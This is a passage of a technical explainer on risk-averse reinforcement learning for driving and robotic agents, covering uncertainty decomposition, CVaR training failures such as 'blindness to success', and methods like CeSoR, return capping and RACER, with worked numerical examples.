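For most driving agents, an ensemble of about five critics with random priors is a reasonable choice if the car's computer can run it. Charpentier and colleagues favour evidential networks on theoretical grounds. These networks output the parameters of a distribution over possible answers in a single pass. Of the four methods Charpentier and colleagues compare, they say only this one meets all their requirements.

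### Splitting the variance

Suppose an agent has five equally credible models of a road. Four give driving fast a 0% chance of a crash, and one gives it a 10% chance. The average is 2%, as in the original choice between two speeds, but now most of the doubt is about which model is right. The four optimistic models predict a return of 10 with no variance. The pessimistic model predicts an average return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−90) = 0, with a variance of 900.

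The law of total variance, which Depeweg and colleagues apply to this problem, separates the two uncertainties:

Var(G) = Var(average return under each model) + average of (variance under each model)

The first term measures model uncertainty and is the variance of the five averages (10, 10, 10, 10 and 0), which is 16. The second term measures outcome uncertainty and is 900/5 = 180. The total is 196, the same as if the agent knew that the crash probability was 2%.

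Model uncertainty is only 8% of the total here, but Clements and colleagues get a larger share from the same law by comparing the models one quantile at a time. In the lowest 10% of outcomes, the models predict 10, 10, 10, 10 and −90, with a variance of 1,600. They agree on the other 90%, so model uncertainty is 0.1 × 1,600 = 160. Outcome uncertainty is 36, the variance of the averaged quantiles, which are −10 for the lowest tenth and 10 for the rest. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) credits Clements and colleagues with first formalising this version. Depeweg and colleagues also offer a version based on entropy.

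| Way of splitting | Model uncertainty | Outcome uncertainty | Model share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, by average return | 16 | 180 | 8% |
| Variance, by quantile | 160 | 36 | 82% |
| Entropy of crash or no crash | 0.05 bits | 0.09 bits | 34% |

All three are correct, but the first measures only disagreement about averages, the second measures disagreement about any part of the distribution, and the third doesn't account for how bad a crash is. A rule such as "slow down when most of the uncertainty is model uncertainty" would therefore lead to opposite behaviour depending on which measure the designer used. The quantile version suits an agent whose objective depends on its worst outcomes.

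Clements and colleagues estimate the quantile version from only two networks. Half the average squared difference between the networks' quantiles gives the model uncertainty, and the covariance between those quantiles gives the outcome uncertainty. The estimates are right on average but can be poor in individual cases. If each network independently has a 20% chance of resembling the pessimistic model, both networks resemble the optimistic model in 64% of pairs, and both uncertainty estimates are zero. In the 32% of pairs that disagree, the estimate of model uncertainty is 500.

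The method did well in a small test. On a grid two cells by five, a route along a cliff ledge returned 4.8 on average but exposed the agent to gusts that had a 5% chance of knocking it off. The safe route always returned 4. An agent that subtracted half the standard deviation due to chance from each average return learned to take the safe route. It used model uncertainty to choose which actions to explore, rather than as a penalty. Over 30 runs, it settled on the safe route sooner and fell less often than an otherwise identical agent that measured chance by the spread of a single critic's predictions. *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition* (2021) adapts the method to decisions in critical care.

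### Combining the models' verdicts

A risk-neutral agent averages the five models, gets 8 for driving fast and 7 for driving slowly, and drives fast. An agent that guards against the worst model compares 0 with 7 and slows down. An agent between these extremes can guard against the pessimistic model but limit the weight it gives that model. At a weight of w, driving fast is worth 10(1 − w), so the agent slows down if the limit is above 30%. SAC-N scores an action by the lowest estimate in an ensemble of critics, and *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generalises it in this direction by allowing other sets of plausible values.

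When an agent uses the lowest estimate in its ensemble, the size of the ensemble implicitly affects how cautious the agent is. If each network has a 20% chance of being pessimistic, an ensemble of five has a 67% chance of containing at least one pessimistic network, and an ensemble of twenty has a 99% chance. An agent with more networks will therefore slow down more often on the same road, with the same data.

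The agent's choice also depends on whether it applies its risk measure to the models' averages or to individual journeys. If it applies the entropic measure with β = 0.01 to the five averages, driving fast scores 7.9, so the agent drives fast. If it applies the same measure to the journeys that the models predict, driving fast scores 6.6, as on the original road, so the agent drives slowly. An agent using the averages would not slow down until β reached about 0.10.

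With CVaR, the designer has to choose between averaging the models' separate CVaRs and pooling the models into one distribution. At a risk level of 5%, driving fast has a CVaR of 10 under each of the four optimistic models and −90 under the pessimistic one, where more than 5% of journeys end in a crash. The average is (4 × 10 − 90)/5 = −10. Pooling is equivalent to picking one model at random for each journey, which gives a 2% chance of a crash and a CVaR of −30.

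Pooling is more pessimistic because the worst journeys can all come from the same model. When each model is scored separately and the scores are averaged, every model contributes equally, so four fifths of the journeys that count are good ones from the optimistic models. In the pooled distribution, crashes under the pessimistic model make up two fifths of the worst 5%. Both scores are below 7, so the agent slows down either way. But if its only alternative to driving fast were a detour returning −20, it would take the detour after pooling and drive fast after averaging.

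The inequality holds for any N models and any risk level:

CVaR(α) of the pooled distribution ≤ (1/N) × the sum of the models' separate CVaR(α)

Stachowicz and Levine (2024) prove this in *RACER* and call the difference the ensemble CVaR gap, which is 20 here. A short proof uses the formula for CVaR with a target b. The pooled calculation must use one target for all the models, while the separate calculations can use the best target for each, so their average can't be lower than the pooled value. The gap is zero when the models agree about their worst outcomes. In the example it is also zero at risk levels of 10% or more, because the worst fraction is then large enough to include all of the pessimistic model's crashes.

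A designer can easily choose between the two by accident when writing the program. Averaging the five critics' lowest quantiles, then their second lowest, and so on, gives a CVaR of −10, while putting all the quantiles into one sorted list gives −30. The single list is the better default because it represents the journeys the agent should expect given its uncertainty. However, it adds no extra penalty for that uncertainty, so an agent that is certain of a 2% crash probability also gets −30.

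### Uncertainty as a sign of danger

Many cautious agents subtract a penalty wherever their models disagree, on the assumption that disagreement indicates danger. *Learning from World Feedback* found almost no relation between disagreement and danger in its obstacle-avoidance tests. A second experiment from 2026 suggests that such a penalty can also hurt performance.

In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms on household tasks such as opening a drawer. The agents learned what counted as success from comparisons between pairs of attempts. They used ensembles to predict the reward, the arm's motion and the long-term return. During training, the planner added a bonus for disagreement among ensemble members to encourage exploration. In an additional test on four tasks, the researchers turned this bonus into a penalty at evaluation by reversing its sign. The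 table gives success rates averaged over training, with outlying runs removed. Standard errors at the final evaluation are in brackets.

| Task | Normal evaluation | Penalty for uncertainty | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee button | 86.2% (3.7) | 51.0% (22.3) | −35.2 |
| Faucet open | 89.5% (7.9) | 85.9% (20.0) | −3.6 |
| Sweep into | 36.4% (12.3) | 6.4% (0.0) | −30.0 |
| Drawer open | 77.7% (4.9) | 30.8% (23.7) | −46.9 |

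Success fell substantially on three tasks, but the small drop on the faucet task was well within the error. Nabail and colleagues speculate that their uncertainty estimates are useful for exploration but not a reliable proxy for risk.

The experiment can't show whether the penalty prevented enough damage to justify the lost success, because it measured success and not harm. The penalty may also have been the wrong size, since the researchers had tuned it for exploration. The estimates for motion and long-term return mixed model uncertainty with chance. The normal evaluation used the learned policy, whereas the penalty acted through the planner, so the comparison may also reflect the switch from policy to planner.

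A simpler reason to doubt penalties on disagreement is that they treat good and bad surprises alike. Suppose four models predict an average return of 10 for driving fast and the fifth predicts 20, perhaps because it predicts light traffic. The variance is 16, the same as in the crash example. An agent that subtracts 1.5 standard deviations from the average scores driving fast at 6 here and at 2 in the crash example. Both scores are below the 7 for driving slowly, so it slows down both times. But in the light-traffic case, even the lowest prediction for driving fast is 10. An agent that judges each action by its lowest predicted return would drive fast there and slow down only when one of its models predicts a crash.

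## Training a policy against its worst outcomes

The obvious way to train a policy for CVaR, a risk measure that averages over the worst outcomes, is to let the agent learn only from its worst episodes. This discards most of the data. It can also trap the agent in a policy that achieves nothing, because the agent never learns from the good episodes that reveal a better one. Methods published since 2022 have reduced the problem, mostly by using the good episodes too.

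### One update

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy's network weights directly. The agent runs a batch of episodes, and an update then makes the actions in good episodes more likely and those in bad episodes less likely. The CVaR policy gradient uses the worst episodes alone. For a batch of N episodes and a risk level α, it is

(1/αN) Σ (Rᵢ − q) ∇ log π(episode i)

The sum covers only the episodes whose return Rᵢ is no higher than q, the cutoff for the worst fraction α of returns. Moving the network's weights in the direction of the last term makes the actions in episode i more likely. Because Rᵢ − q is never positive, the update can only make those actions less likely, and its effect is stronger the further the return fell below q.

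Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, used batches of 400 episodes. At a risk level of 5%, the agent learns only from the worst 20. Suppose the agent in the choice between two speeds drives fast on half its journeys. A typical batch then contains 200 slow journeys that return 7, 196 fast ones that return 10, and 4 crashes that return −90. The worst 20 are the 4 crashes and 16 of the slow journeys, so q is 7. Each slow journey gets a weight of 7 − 7 = 0, and each crash gets −90 − 7 = −97. The update correctly makes driving fast less likely, but only 4 of the 400 journeys contribute to it.

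A designer can instead train the policy, often called the actor, to maximise the CVaR of the returns predicted by a distributional critic. If the critic outputs 50 quantiles and the risk level is 10%, the actor is trained to choose actions whose lowest five quantiles have the highest average. The critic learns from every step, and the actor gets a score for each action instead of one for the whole episode. But the actor still responds only to the lowest quantiles, which depend on a few bad outcomes.

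### Blindness to success

Greenberg and colleagues built a small test, the Guarded Maze, in which both approaches fail. The agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses 1 point per step, up to 32 points. The short route crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and charges a fine. The fine averages 32 points and follows an exponential distribution, so most fines are modest and a few are very large. A longer route avoids the zone.

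A crossing costs 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points in fines on average, which is less than the cost of the extra steps, so a risk-neutral agent should take the short route. At a risk level of 5%, the score for the short route depends on the worst quarter of encounters with the guard. The fine in those averages about 76 points, so the long route is far better. The trained agents scored as follows:

| Training method | Average return | CVaR at 5% |
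|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| Risk-neutral distributional critic | 3 | −73 |
| CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| Distributional critic, CVaR applied only after training | −32 | −39 |
| Distributional critic, CVaR applied during training | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR (Greenberg and colleagues' own method) | 2 | −7 |

The CVaR policy gradient produced an agent that avoided the guard but never reached the target, so it lost the full 32 points every time. Applying CVaR to a distributional critic during training gave the same scores. Applying it only after training gave worse scores, because the critic's predictions were for an agent that would go on to act in a risk-neutral way.

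The agent found the long route during training. At first, about 70% of episodes reached the target by the short route and about 10% by the long one. In a batch of 400, that is 280 short trips, and the agent meets the guard in about 56 of them. On a rough calculation, 15 of those end with a fine large enough to push the return below −32. The worst 20 episodes are therefore these 15 and a few in which the agent never reached the target. None of the 40 long trips is among them, because a long trip has a return of about 2.

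The update then discouraged the short route, and the long route's share of episodes rose to as much as 50% around the 15th batch. But after about ten updates, the worst 20 episodes in most batches were all failures to arrive, with a return of exactly −32. The threshold q was then also −32, so every weight Rᵢ − q was zero and the agent learned nothing from those batches. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success", because the agent acted correctly in up to 200 episodes in a batch and the update used none of them.

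The agent got stuck being too cautious in the maze, but the same problem can keep it driving recklessly on an icy road. Suppose that driving fast now leads to a crash 10% of the time, and that the agent drives fast on 90% of its journeys. A typical batch has 36 crashes, 324 successful fast journeys and 40 slow journeys that all return 7. The worst 20 journeys are all crashes that return −90, so the update is zero and the agent keeps driving fast.

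Greenberg and colleagues also proved how unlikely an agent is to escape by luck. Suppose that the worst fraction β of a policy's episodes all have the same return, and that β is larger than the risk level α. They call this a tail barrier. The probability that the agent gets past it within n updates is at most

n e^(−2N(β − α)²)

With 400 episodes per batch, a risk level of 5% and a barrier of 25%, the exponent is −2 × 400 × 0.2² = −32. Even over a million updates, the probability of escape is below one in ten million. A typical batch contains 100 episodes from the barrier, and the update stays at zero unless that number falls to about 20. Such a drop is less likely in larger batches, because the barrier's share of each batch tends to stay closer to its average. A narrow barrier is easier to escape. For a barrier of 10%, the exponent is only −2, and the formula gives no useful limit on the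 probability of escape after eight updates. The barrier in the maze eventually covered about 90% of episodes.

Starting from a trained risk-neutral policy did not help in the maze either, because that policy already favoured the short route.

### The remedy from 2022

CeSoR (Cross-entropy Soft-Risk) gradually changes the risk level and also changes the conditions the agent meets. The risk level starts at 100%, which is risk-neutral, and falls linearly to its target over the first 80% of training. In the maze, with 250 updates and a target of 5%, it was 52.5% after 100 updates and reached 5% after 200. While the level is high, successful episodes count towards the update.

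With this schedule alone, the agent learned the short route. It may have stopped trying the long route before the objective clearly favoured it. Judging by the average returns in the table, the long route scores better once the risk level falls below about 76%, which happens after roughly 50 updates.

CeSoR therefore also makes dangerous conditions more common in training, using the cross-entropy method. After each batch, it finds the conditions that went with the worst returns and shifts the next batch towards them. In the maze, it could raise both the chance of a guard and the average fine. One fifth of each batch keeps the ordinary conditions, so that training still covers the full range if the dangerous ones change. Once the agent had learned to avoid the guard, the fines no longer affected its return, and the conditions drifted back to normal.

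The update corrects for this over-sampling by weighting each episode by its probability under ordinary conditions divided by its probability under the altered ones. If the chance of a guard rises from 20% to 50%, an episode with a guard gets a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and one without gets 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Over-sampling makes the update less noisy. Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling exactly the worst 5% of episodes would cut the update's variance at least 20-fold, although the method only approximates this in practice.

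They also credit the over-sampling with keeping the agent risk-averse while the risk level is still high. Exact weights would cancel that effect on average, but their method limits the weights to between 1/5 and 5, so the most heavily over-sampled conditions count for more than they should. This may explain part of the effect. The maze required both over-sampling and the schedule. With over-sampling alone, the agent got stuck in the same way as with the standard method.

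CeSoR needs some control over the training conditions. This is easy in a simulator and possible to a degree on real roads, where a designer can choose the hours and routes for collecting data.

### Following an erratic driver

Greenberg and colleagues also tested CeSoR in a simple simulation called the Driving Game. The agent follows another car for 30 seconds and has to stay as close as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car randomly drives on, accelerates, slows down, changes lane or brakes hard. Hard braking has a 0.2% chance each time, so it happens in about 4% of episodes. The agent sees the leading car's relative position and speed with a delay of 0.7 seconds, and chooses every half second whether to accelerate, slow down, steer left or right, or carry on. The risk level was 1%, so the standard method would learn from the worst 4 episodes out of 400.

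CeSoR lowered the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the baselines. Its agent stayed farther from the leader than the risk-neutral agent did and used the accelerator and brake less often. It avoided all the rare accidents that the risk-neutral agent had.

The standard CVaR policy gradient failed to learn a reasonable policy. Its agent stayed too far behind the leader and had a worse CVaR than the risk-neutral agent, which was not trained for CVaR. The 28% is uncertain because the published spread of scores is across test episodes, not repeated training runs. In a second run, which compared CeSoR with partial versions of itself, returns differed slightly but the full method again did best.

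### What later methods changed

CeSoR still discards most of each batch once the risk level reaches its target. In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) keep every episode but count any return R above a cap C as C, so the agent maximises the average of min(R, C). They prove that any policy that maximises this average also maximises CVaR, provided that C equals the value at risk of the best CVaR policy.

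On the icy road, the best policy is to drive slowly, which returns 7, so the correct cap is 7. A successful fast journey then counts as 7 instead of 10, so driving fast averages 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × (−90) = −2.7, while driving slowly still returns 7. All 400 journeys now contribute to the update, which favours driving slowly.

The designer does not know the correct cap in advance, so Mead and colleagues move it a little towards the current policy's value at risk after each update. On the icy road, the value at risk would initially be −90, and a cap of −90 would make every journey count the same. To prevent this, they set a minimum cap just above the score of a policy that does nothing. If a parked car scored 0, a cap of 1 would be enough to favour driving slowly over both driving fast and staying parked. A cap that is too high makes the agent bolder. On the original road, with its 2% chance of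 a crash, any cap above about 9 would make the agent drive fast.

Capping also works step by step, which helps the agent learn which actions mattered. The reward for each step becomes the change in min(R, C), where R is the total reward so far and C is the cap. Mead and colleagues report consistently better results than the baselines in tests that included a betting game, a road network and versions of the Guarded Maze.

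Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, published in January, exploit the fact that CVaR is the average of the quantiles below the risk level. A critic can learn to improve quantiles one step at a time from all the data, whereas static CVaR has no such decomposition. Their objective is

(1 − ω) CVaR(α) + ω × (average of VaR(u) for u between 0 and α)

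The two terms have the same value, so mixing them does not change the goal. Training estimates their gradients differently, and the quantile term lets successful episodes contribute to the estimate. The designer can reduce ω to zero later in training. Luo and Delage have not proved that the quantile updates lead to the best policy from any starting point.

Luo and Delage tested the quantile method with only 20 episodes per update and ten random seeds. In a maze with a risk level of 10%, the standard CVaR gradient had only two episodes per update to learn from and failed. Return capping achieved high returns but didn't settle on the safe route with every seed, even with the correct cap available. The quantile method learned the safe route quickly and reliably. In a simulated moon landing, where touching down on the right brought a random bonus or penalty, only the quantile method learned to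 land on the left almost every time. The comparison may be slightly unfair to return capping, because Luo and Delage replaced its original PPO updates with a simpler kind. The danger in these tasks is also not much like a crash, because it comes from a noisy reward that can be good or bad.

*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, February 2026) improved the methods that give the agent a target for its total reward. In the older form, the agent gets no signal until the episode ends, when it learns how far it fell short. Muni and colleagues spread this signal over the episode, so that each step's reward is the resulting change in the shortfall. Suppose an agent can lose 15 points before it misses its target. The first 15 points it loses carry no penalty, and every point after that counts in full. If it can lose only 8 more points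 and loses 10, the reward for that step is −2.

Return capping gives the same step rewards when there is no discounting. Muni and colleagues add a proof of convergence that covers discounting, and they learn the best actions for every target at once. Each risk level starts from its own target and gets its own policy, so one training run can serve them all.

The experiments used a grid where the agent lost 1 point for each step and 10 for entering a crater, with ten seeds and 10,000 test episodes for each policy. As the risk level fell, the agent entered fewer craters, and it switched to a longer route at a level of around 50% to 60%. The agent used tables of values instead of neural networks, with 5,000 possible targets for every position, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work with camera images.

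An agent can also look for the safest action when it has to act, by simulating many possible futures. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expected Values*, published in October, adapted Monte Carlo tree search, the planning method behind the Go program AlphaGo. Standard versions store an average return for each action in the tree. Trinh and colleagues store a distribution and favour actions with a high CVaR, plus a bonus for actions that the search has rarely tried. Their CATSO version uses a list of possible returns, and PATSO stores the returns that actually occurred, merging similar ones to save memory. The table gives the average number of catastrophes in 200 test runs, over 50 seeds:

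| Task | Three standard searches | CATSO | PATSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded maze (large fine) | 60–62 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Cliff shortcut (fall) | 7.7–8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Betting game (bankruptcy) | 21–23 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| Road network (largest cost) | 2.8–3.4 | 3.4 | 0 |

The road network is the closest of these tests to driving, and CATSO was no safer on it than the standard searches. Its average over the worst 5% of journeys was −31.4, compared with about −31.7 for the standard searches and −28.2 for PATSO. CATSO estimated its own objective, nested CVaR, more accurately than PATSO did, but the test measured whole journeys. Tree search also needs a simulator when it makes a decision, and these tests used between 10,000 and 100,000 simulated runs.

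All of these methods assume separate episodes, a limited planning horizon or discounting of later rewards. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) covers systems that run indefinitely, such as energy storage, by minimising the average cost of their worst operating periods.

For a driving agent that trains in a simulator, return capping is a sensible first choice because it mostly changes the rewards and works with PPO. The quantile method did better in Luo and Delage's tests but needs an extra critic and more new code. Over-sampling dangerous conditions addresses a different problem, that events such as hard braking are rare, and a designer could combine it with either method.

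### Signs of failure in the training log

This kind of failure is easy to miss because the agent's CVaR can improve while it happens. In the Guarded Maze, the agent that never reached the target had a CVaR of −32, better than the risk-neutral agent's −63. The designer should calculate beforehand the score of a policy that does nothing. If the CVaR and the average return both settle at that value, the agent has probably learned to do nothing.

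A more direct sign is the number of episodes whose return is strictly below the threshold q, since only these affect the update. At a risk level of 5%, there should be close to 20 such episodes in a batch of 400. In the maze, the number fell to zero after about the tenth update. The policy still kept changing for a while because the optimiser carried over momentum from earlier updates, so changes in the network's weights do not prove that the agent is still learning.

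The log should also record the success rate for the whole batch alongside the rate for the episodes used in the update. In the maze, up to 50% of a batch succeeded, but none of the episodes used in the update did. A gap that wide means that the agent is not learning from the successes it has found. The success rate in training can also be misleading. Greenberg and colleagues' agents chose actions at random according to the policy's probabilities during training, but always took the most likely action in tests. The maze agent often reached the target by chance in training but never in the final test.

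If the designer over-samples dangerous conditions, the average return in them should fall to roughly the CVaR under ordinary conditions. In a test on allocating computer servers, one setting of CeSoR left the average return near its ordinary level, which showed that the over-sampling wasn't working. With return capping, the designer should record the cap and the share of returns above it. If the cap stays at its minimum and almost every return is higher, nearly all episodes get the same capped return and the agent has little to learn from.

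Finally, the designer should train a risk-neutral agent on the same task and compare the two on CVaR. If the risk-averse agent scores worse, as the standard method's agent did in the Driving Game, its training has failed and the risk-neutral policy is safer.

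## Changing the level of caution during training

CeSoR starts out risk-neutral and becomes more cautious during training. Two methods that researchers have tried on real vehicles instead start cautiously and relax as the agent learns. Both approaches make sense, and the choice between them depends mainly on how serious a crash would be during training.

### Tightening in simulation, loosening on the road

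A crash in a simulator uses computing time but does no damage. The main danger there is that an agent that learns only from its worst episodes never finds out how to finish a journey, so it can help to start risk-neutral and make the agent more cautious later. A crash on a real road does damage, and the agent knows least at the beginning. Suppose an agent driving at full speed would crash on 20% of its first 500 journeys and 2% of the next 500, giving 100 crashes in the first half of training and 10 in the second. The first 100 crashes would be useful data in a simulator, but on a road they are the ones the designer most needs to prevent.

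The two schedules also change different things. CeSoR changes the risk level, whereas the methods for real vehicles add caution where the agent's models disagree. This added caution can fade as the agent collects data, even if the risk level stays fixed. A designer can therefore combine the two by training an agent in a simulator with a falling risk level, then starting again at low speed in a real car.

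### Colliding slowly at first

A robot that learns from its own experience has to hit some things before it can learn to avoid them. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, tried to make sure that it hit them slowly. Their robot used a neural network to predict, from a camera image and a planned series of movements, whether it would collide within the next one to two seconds. They trained a bootstrapped ensemble of these networks, with dropout, and measured how far the predictions differed. The robot then raised its estimate of the collision probability according to this disagreement:

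P = L(m + λs), where L(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y))

Here m is the average of the networks' raw outputs, s is their standard deviation, and λ sets how much the disagreement counts. An average output of −4 means a collision probability of 1.8%. With λ = 2, this rises to 2.2% when the networks nearly agree (s = 0.1) and to 12% when they disagree more (s = 1). The method adds the disagreement before applying L because L turns very negative outputs into nearly equal probabilities. For example, outputs of −8 and −4 both give probabilities below 2%.

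The planner then chooses the movements with the lowest cost:

cost = task cost + P × c × speed²

where c is the weight on collisions. Halving the speed cuts the collision term to a quarter, so a robot that expects a collision has a strong reason to slow down. Suppose that the task cost is the squared difference from a target speed of 1.2 metres per second, that c is 10, and that P is the same at every speed. The best speed is then 1.2/(1 + 10P). That is 0.98 metres per second when the networks nearly agree and 0.55 when they don't.

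Kahn and colleagues first tested this on a simulated drone that had to fly past a pillar at 0.5 metres per second. When the drone did not account for its uncertainty, it ended up close to the target speed but had high-speed collisions during training. Accounting for uncertainty lowered the speed of the collisions. Larger values of λ slowed learning, and with the largest value the drone never reached its best possible performance.

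A drone that was slower everywhere would also have gentler collisions. To test this, the researchers replaced the measured uncertainty with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made training no safer and made the drone worse at its task. A constant of 100 made training much safer, but performance dropped sharply. The networks' disagreement was therefore helping the drone to slow down in the right places. Raising the collision weight c did not make training safer. This may be because an inexperienced network can predict a collision probability close to zero, so multiplying it by a larger penalty has little effect.

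The real drone had to fly around a single obstacle at 1.6 metres per second. It started with data from six flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes. During training, the pilot took over whenever a crash was imminent, and the researchers counted each takeover as a collision. Over five repeats, the drone that allowed for its uncertainty (λ = 2) had substantially fewer collisions, particularly at high speed, but it learned more slowly and its final performance was worse.

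In the last trial, a tenth-scale car learned to drive at 1.2 metres per second from about 15 minutes of experience per run. Allowing for uncertainty (λ = 1) reduced crashes above 0.6 metres per second by 13%, and final speeds were similar. Both versions eventually avoided collisions on almost 70% of their drives. The 13% reduction is weak evidence because each version had only two runs.

### A speed limit that rises with confidence

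Stachowicz and Levine used the same principle for faster off-road driving. Their method, RACER, trains a policy to maximise the CVaR of the pooled predictions of several distributional critics. It also gives the car a speed limit that starts low and changes during training. The limit turns the speed v that the policy requests into

μ + η tanh((v − μ)/η)

where μ is the middle of the allowed range and η is half its width. If the range is 0 to 2 metres per second, a request for 1.2 is almost unchanged, while a request for 4 becomes 1.995. If the limit rises to 3, the request for 1.2 still hardly changes, but the request for 4 becomes 2.9. The car can therefore keep what it has learned about slow driving as the limit moves.

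Training adjusts the limit to increase the pooled CVaR, averaged over situations the car has already encountered. The critics' predictions tend to differ for speeds the car has never tried, which lowers the pooled CVaR and keeps the limit down. As the car drives close to the limit, the critics learn more about speeds near it. If they all predict that slightly faster driving is safe, the limit rises. Their predictions for untried speeds can also match by accident, so RACER trains them to make more spread-out predictions for actions beyond the limit.

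In simulation, a vehicle earned rewards for driving quickly towards randomly placed goals, and an episode ended with no reward if the vehicle rolled over. The table compares RACER with soft actor-critic, a standard learning method, and with two safer variants of that method. It shows total rollovers during 250,000 training steps and the average speed at the end, averaged over five seeds.

| Method | Rollovers, flat ground | Final speed, flat (m/s) | Rollovers, bumpy ground | Final speed, bumpy (m/s) |
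|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 |
| With a constraint on failures | 273 | 5.93 | 315 | 4.24 |
| With a critic that blocks unsafe actions | 245 | 5.91 | 265 | 3.99 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 |
| RACER without model uncertainty | 122 | 6.10 | 165 | 4.60 |
| RACER without the speed limit | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 |

On flat ground, RACER had 76% fewer rollovers than soft actor-critic and, surprisingly for a more cautious agent, ended up 16% faster. Stachowicz and Levine offer the plausible hypothesis that rare crashes distort an ordinary critic's estimates, so an agent that crashes less learns more accurate values for everything else.

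The last two rows show what each part of the method contributed. Without the speed limit, the car rolled over more often, mostly early in training, but was slightly faster at the end, so the limit makes learning safer without improving the final policy. Without model uncertainty, rollovers increased by about two thirds or more, and the car was slower on flat ground but not on bumpy ground. Both versions still rolled over less than half as often as soft actor-critic, so much of the benefit probably comes from using CVaR at all.

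A risk level of about 10% worked best. At that level, the car was faster than a risk-neutral one and had far fewer rollovers. At levels of 5% or below, its performance fell sharply. These figures don't transfer directly to other tasks, because RACER applies the same risk level afresh in every situation.

One recorded rollover shows why pooling the critics' predictions matters. Shortly before the car tipped over, only one critic in the ensemble predicted that it might. The average of the pooled predictions stayed high, so a risk-neutral agent would have had little reason to react, but their CVaR dropped sharply.

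The trial on a real tenth-scale car was much smaller. The car learned to drive round an outdoor figure-eight course, using satellite positioning and motion sensors:

| Method | Failures in training | Failures above 2 m/s | Lap time (s) | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 4 | 2 | 5.9 | 2.92 |
| RACER | 2 | 0 | 5.2 | 3.32 |

The paper's introduction describes this as cutting failures by more than half, but the table shows exactly half. If the two methods were equally likely to fail, RACER would still have two or fewer of the six failures about a third of the time, so the results agree with the simulation but add little evidence.

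RACER also needs a set of actions that are safe from the start. Low speeds are usually safe, but a car that crosses a railway or joins a motorway at walking pace is in more danger than one that keeps up with traffic. Stachowicz and Levine say that their method does not provide the true safety constraint that a full-sized autonomous car would need.

### What more data removes and what it leaves

More data does not always make a cautious agent speed up. Consider again the agent with five equally credible models of a road, four predicting no crashes and one predicting a 10% chance. At a risk level of 5%, the pooled CVaR of driving fast is −30, so the agent takes the slow option, which returns 7. After more data, the models might come to agree on any of the following crash probabilities:

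| Crash probability | Average return of driving fast | CVaR at 5% | Risk-neutral agent | CVaR agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | Fast | Fast |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 8 | Fast | Fast |
| 2% | 8 | −30 | Fast | Slow |
| 10% | 0 | −90 | Slow | Slow |

If the models all settle on 2%, they no longer disagree, and caution from ignorance ends. But driving fast still has a CVaR of −30, so the CVaR agent keeps driving slowly. RACER's speed limit rises only when the critics agree that driving faster is safe.

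A designer may want only the caution that comes from ignorance, and want it to disappear with experience. Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, propose a method that does this. The agent keeps Dirichlet counts of what has followed each action, which give it a range of plausible models. Each model predicts an average value for what comes next, and the agent uses a chosen quantile of these averages:

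value of an action = reward + γ × quantile of the models' average next values

The quantile level controls how the agent responds to what it doesn't know. In the five-model example, the average returns for driving fast are 10, 10, 10, 10 and 0. At a quantile level of 10%, the agent uses the 0 and drives slowly, while at 50% it uses a 10 and drives fast. At 90%, an action scores well if even a few plausible models predict a good result, so the agent is more likely to try actions it knows little about.

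If all the models agree on a 2% crash probability, every quantile is 8. The agent then drives fast at any quantile level and crashes on one journey in fifty. Song and colleagues state that their method deals with risk from limited data, not danger in the environment itself. A driving agent would also need a measure such as CVaR.

They also prove how quickly the effect of the quantile fades. For a single decision, ignoring discounting, it shifts the estimated value by an average of about

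zσ / √n

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcomes and n is the number of times the agent has tried the action. The number z depends on the quantile level, and is −1.28 at 10%, 0 at 50% and 1.28 at 90%. Because of the square root, 100 times as much data reduces the effect to a tenth.

On the road with a 2% crash probability, σ is 14. After 100 fast journeys, a quantile level of 10% lowers the estimate by about 1.8 points, from 8 to 6.2, so the agent drives slowly. The agent switches to driving fast at about 320 fast journeys, and by 10,000 the reduction is only 0.18. The formula is a large-sample approximation and can be inaccurate when bad outcomes are rare. About 13% of agents would see no crash in their first 100 fast journeys and would already have switched to driving fast.

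### A different level for each action

The agent does not have to wait for its caution to fade. Song and colleagues also raise the quantile level during training, by a different amount for each action. They divide training into short periods of random length, and in period k the level is

1 − δ r ln(2k)/√k

or a fixed minimum, whichever is higher. Here r is how often the agent has tried the action in that state, relative to the average over all states and actions, and δ controls the strength of the effect. With the settings from one of their experiments (δ = 10 and a minimum of 20%), the levels are:

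| Period | Tried as often as average | Tried a fifth as often | Tried a tenth as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 100 | 20% | 20% | 47% |
| 900 | 20% | 50% | 75% |

The experiment lasted about 900 periods, so the agent stayed pessimistic throughout about actions it tried often. It became optimistic only about those it had rarely tried. This encourages exploration, but it could be a problem in a car, where an action may be rare because it is dangerous. A driving agent would need a separate safeguard against trying such actions just because it had little data on them.

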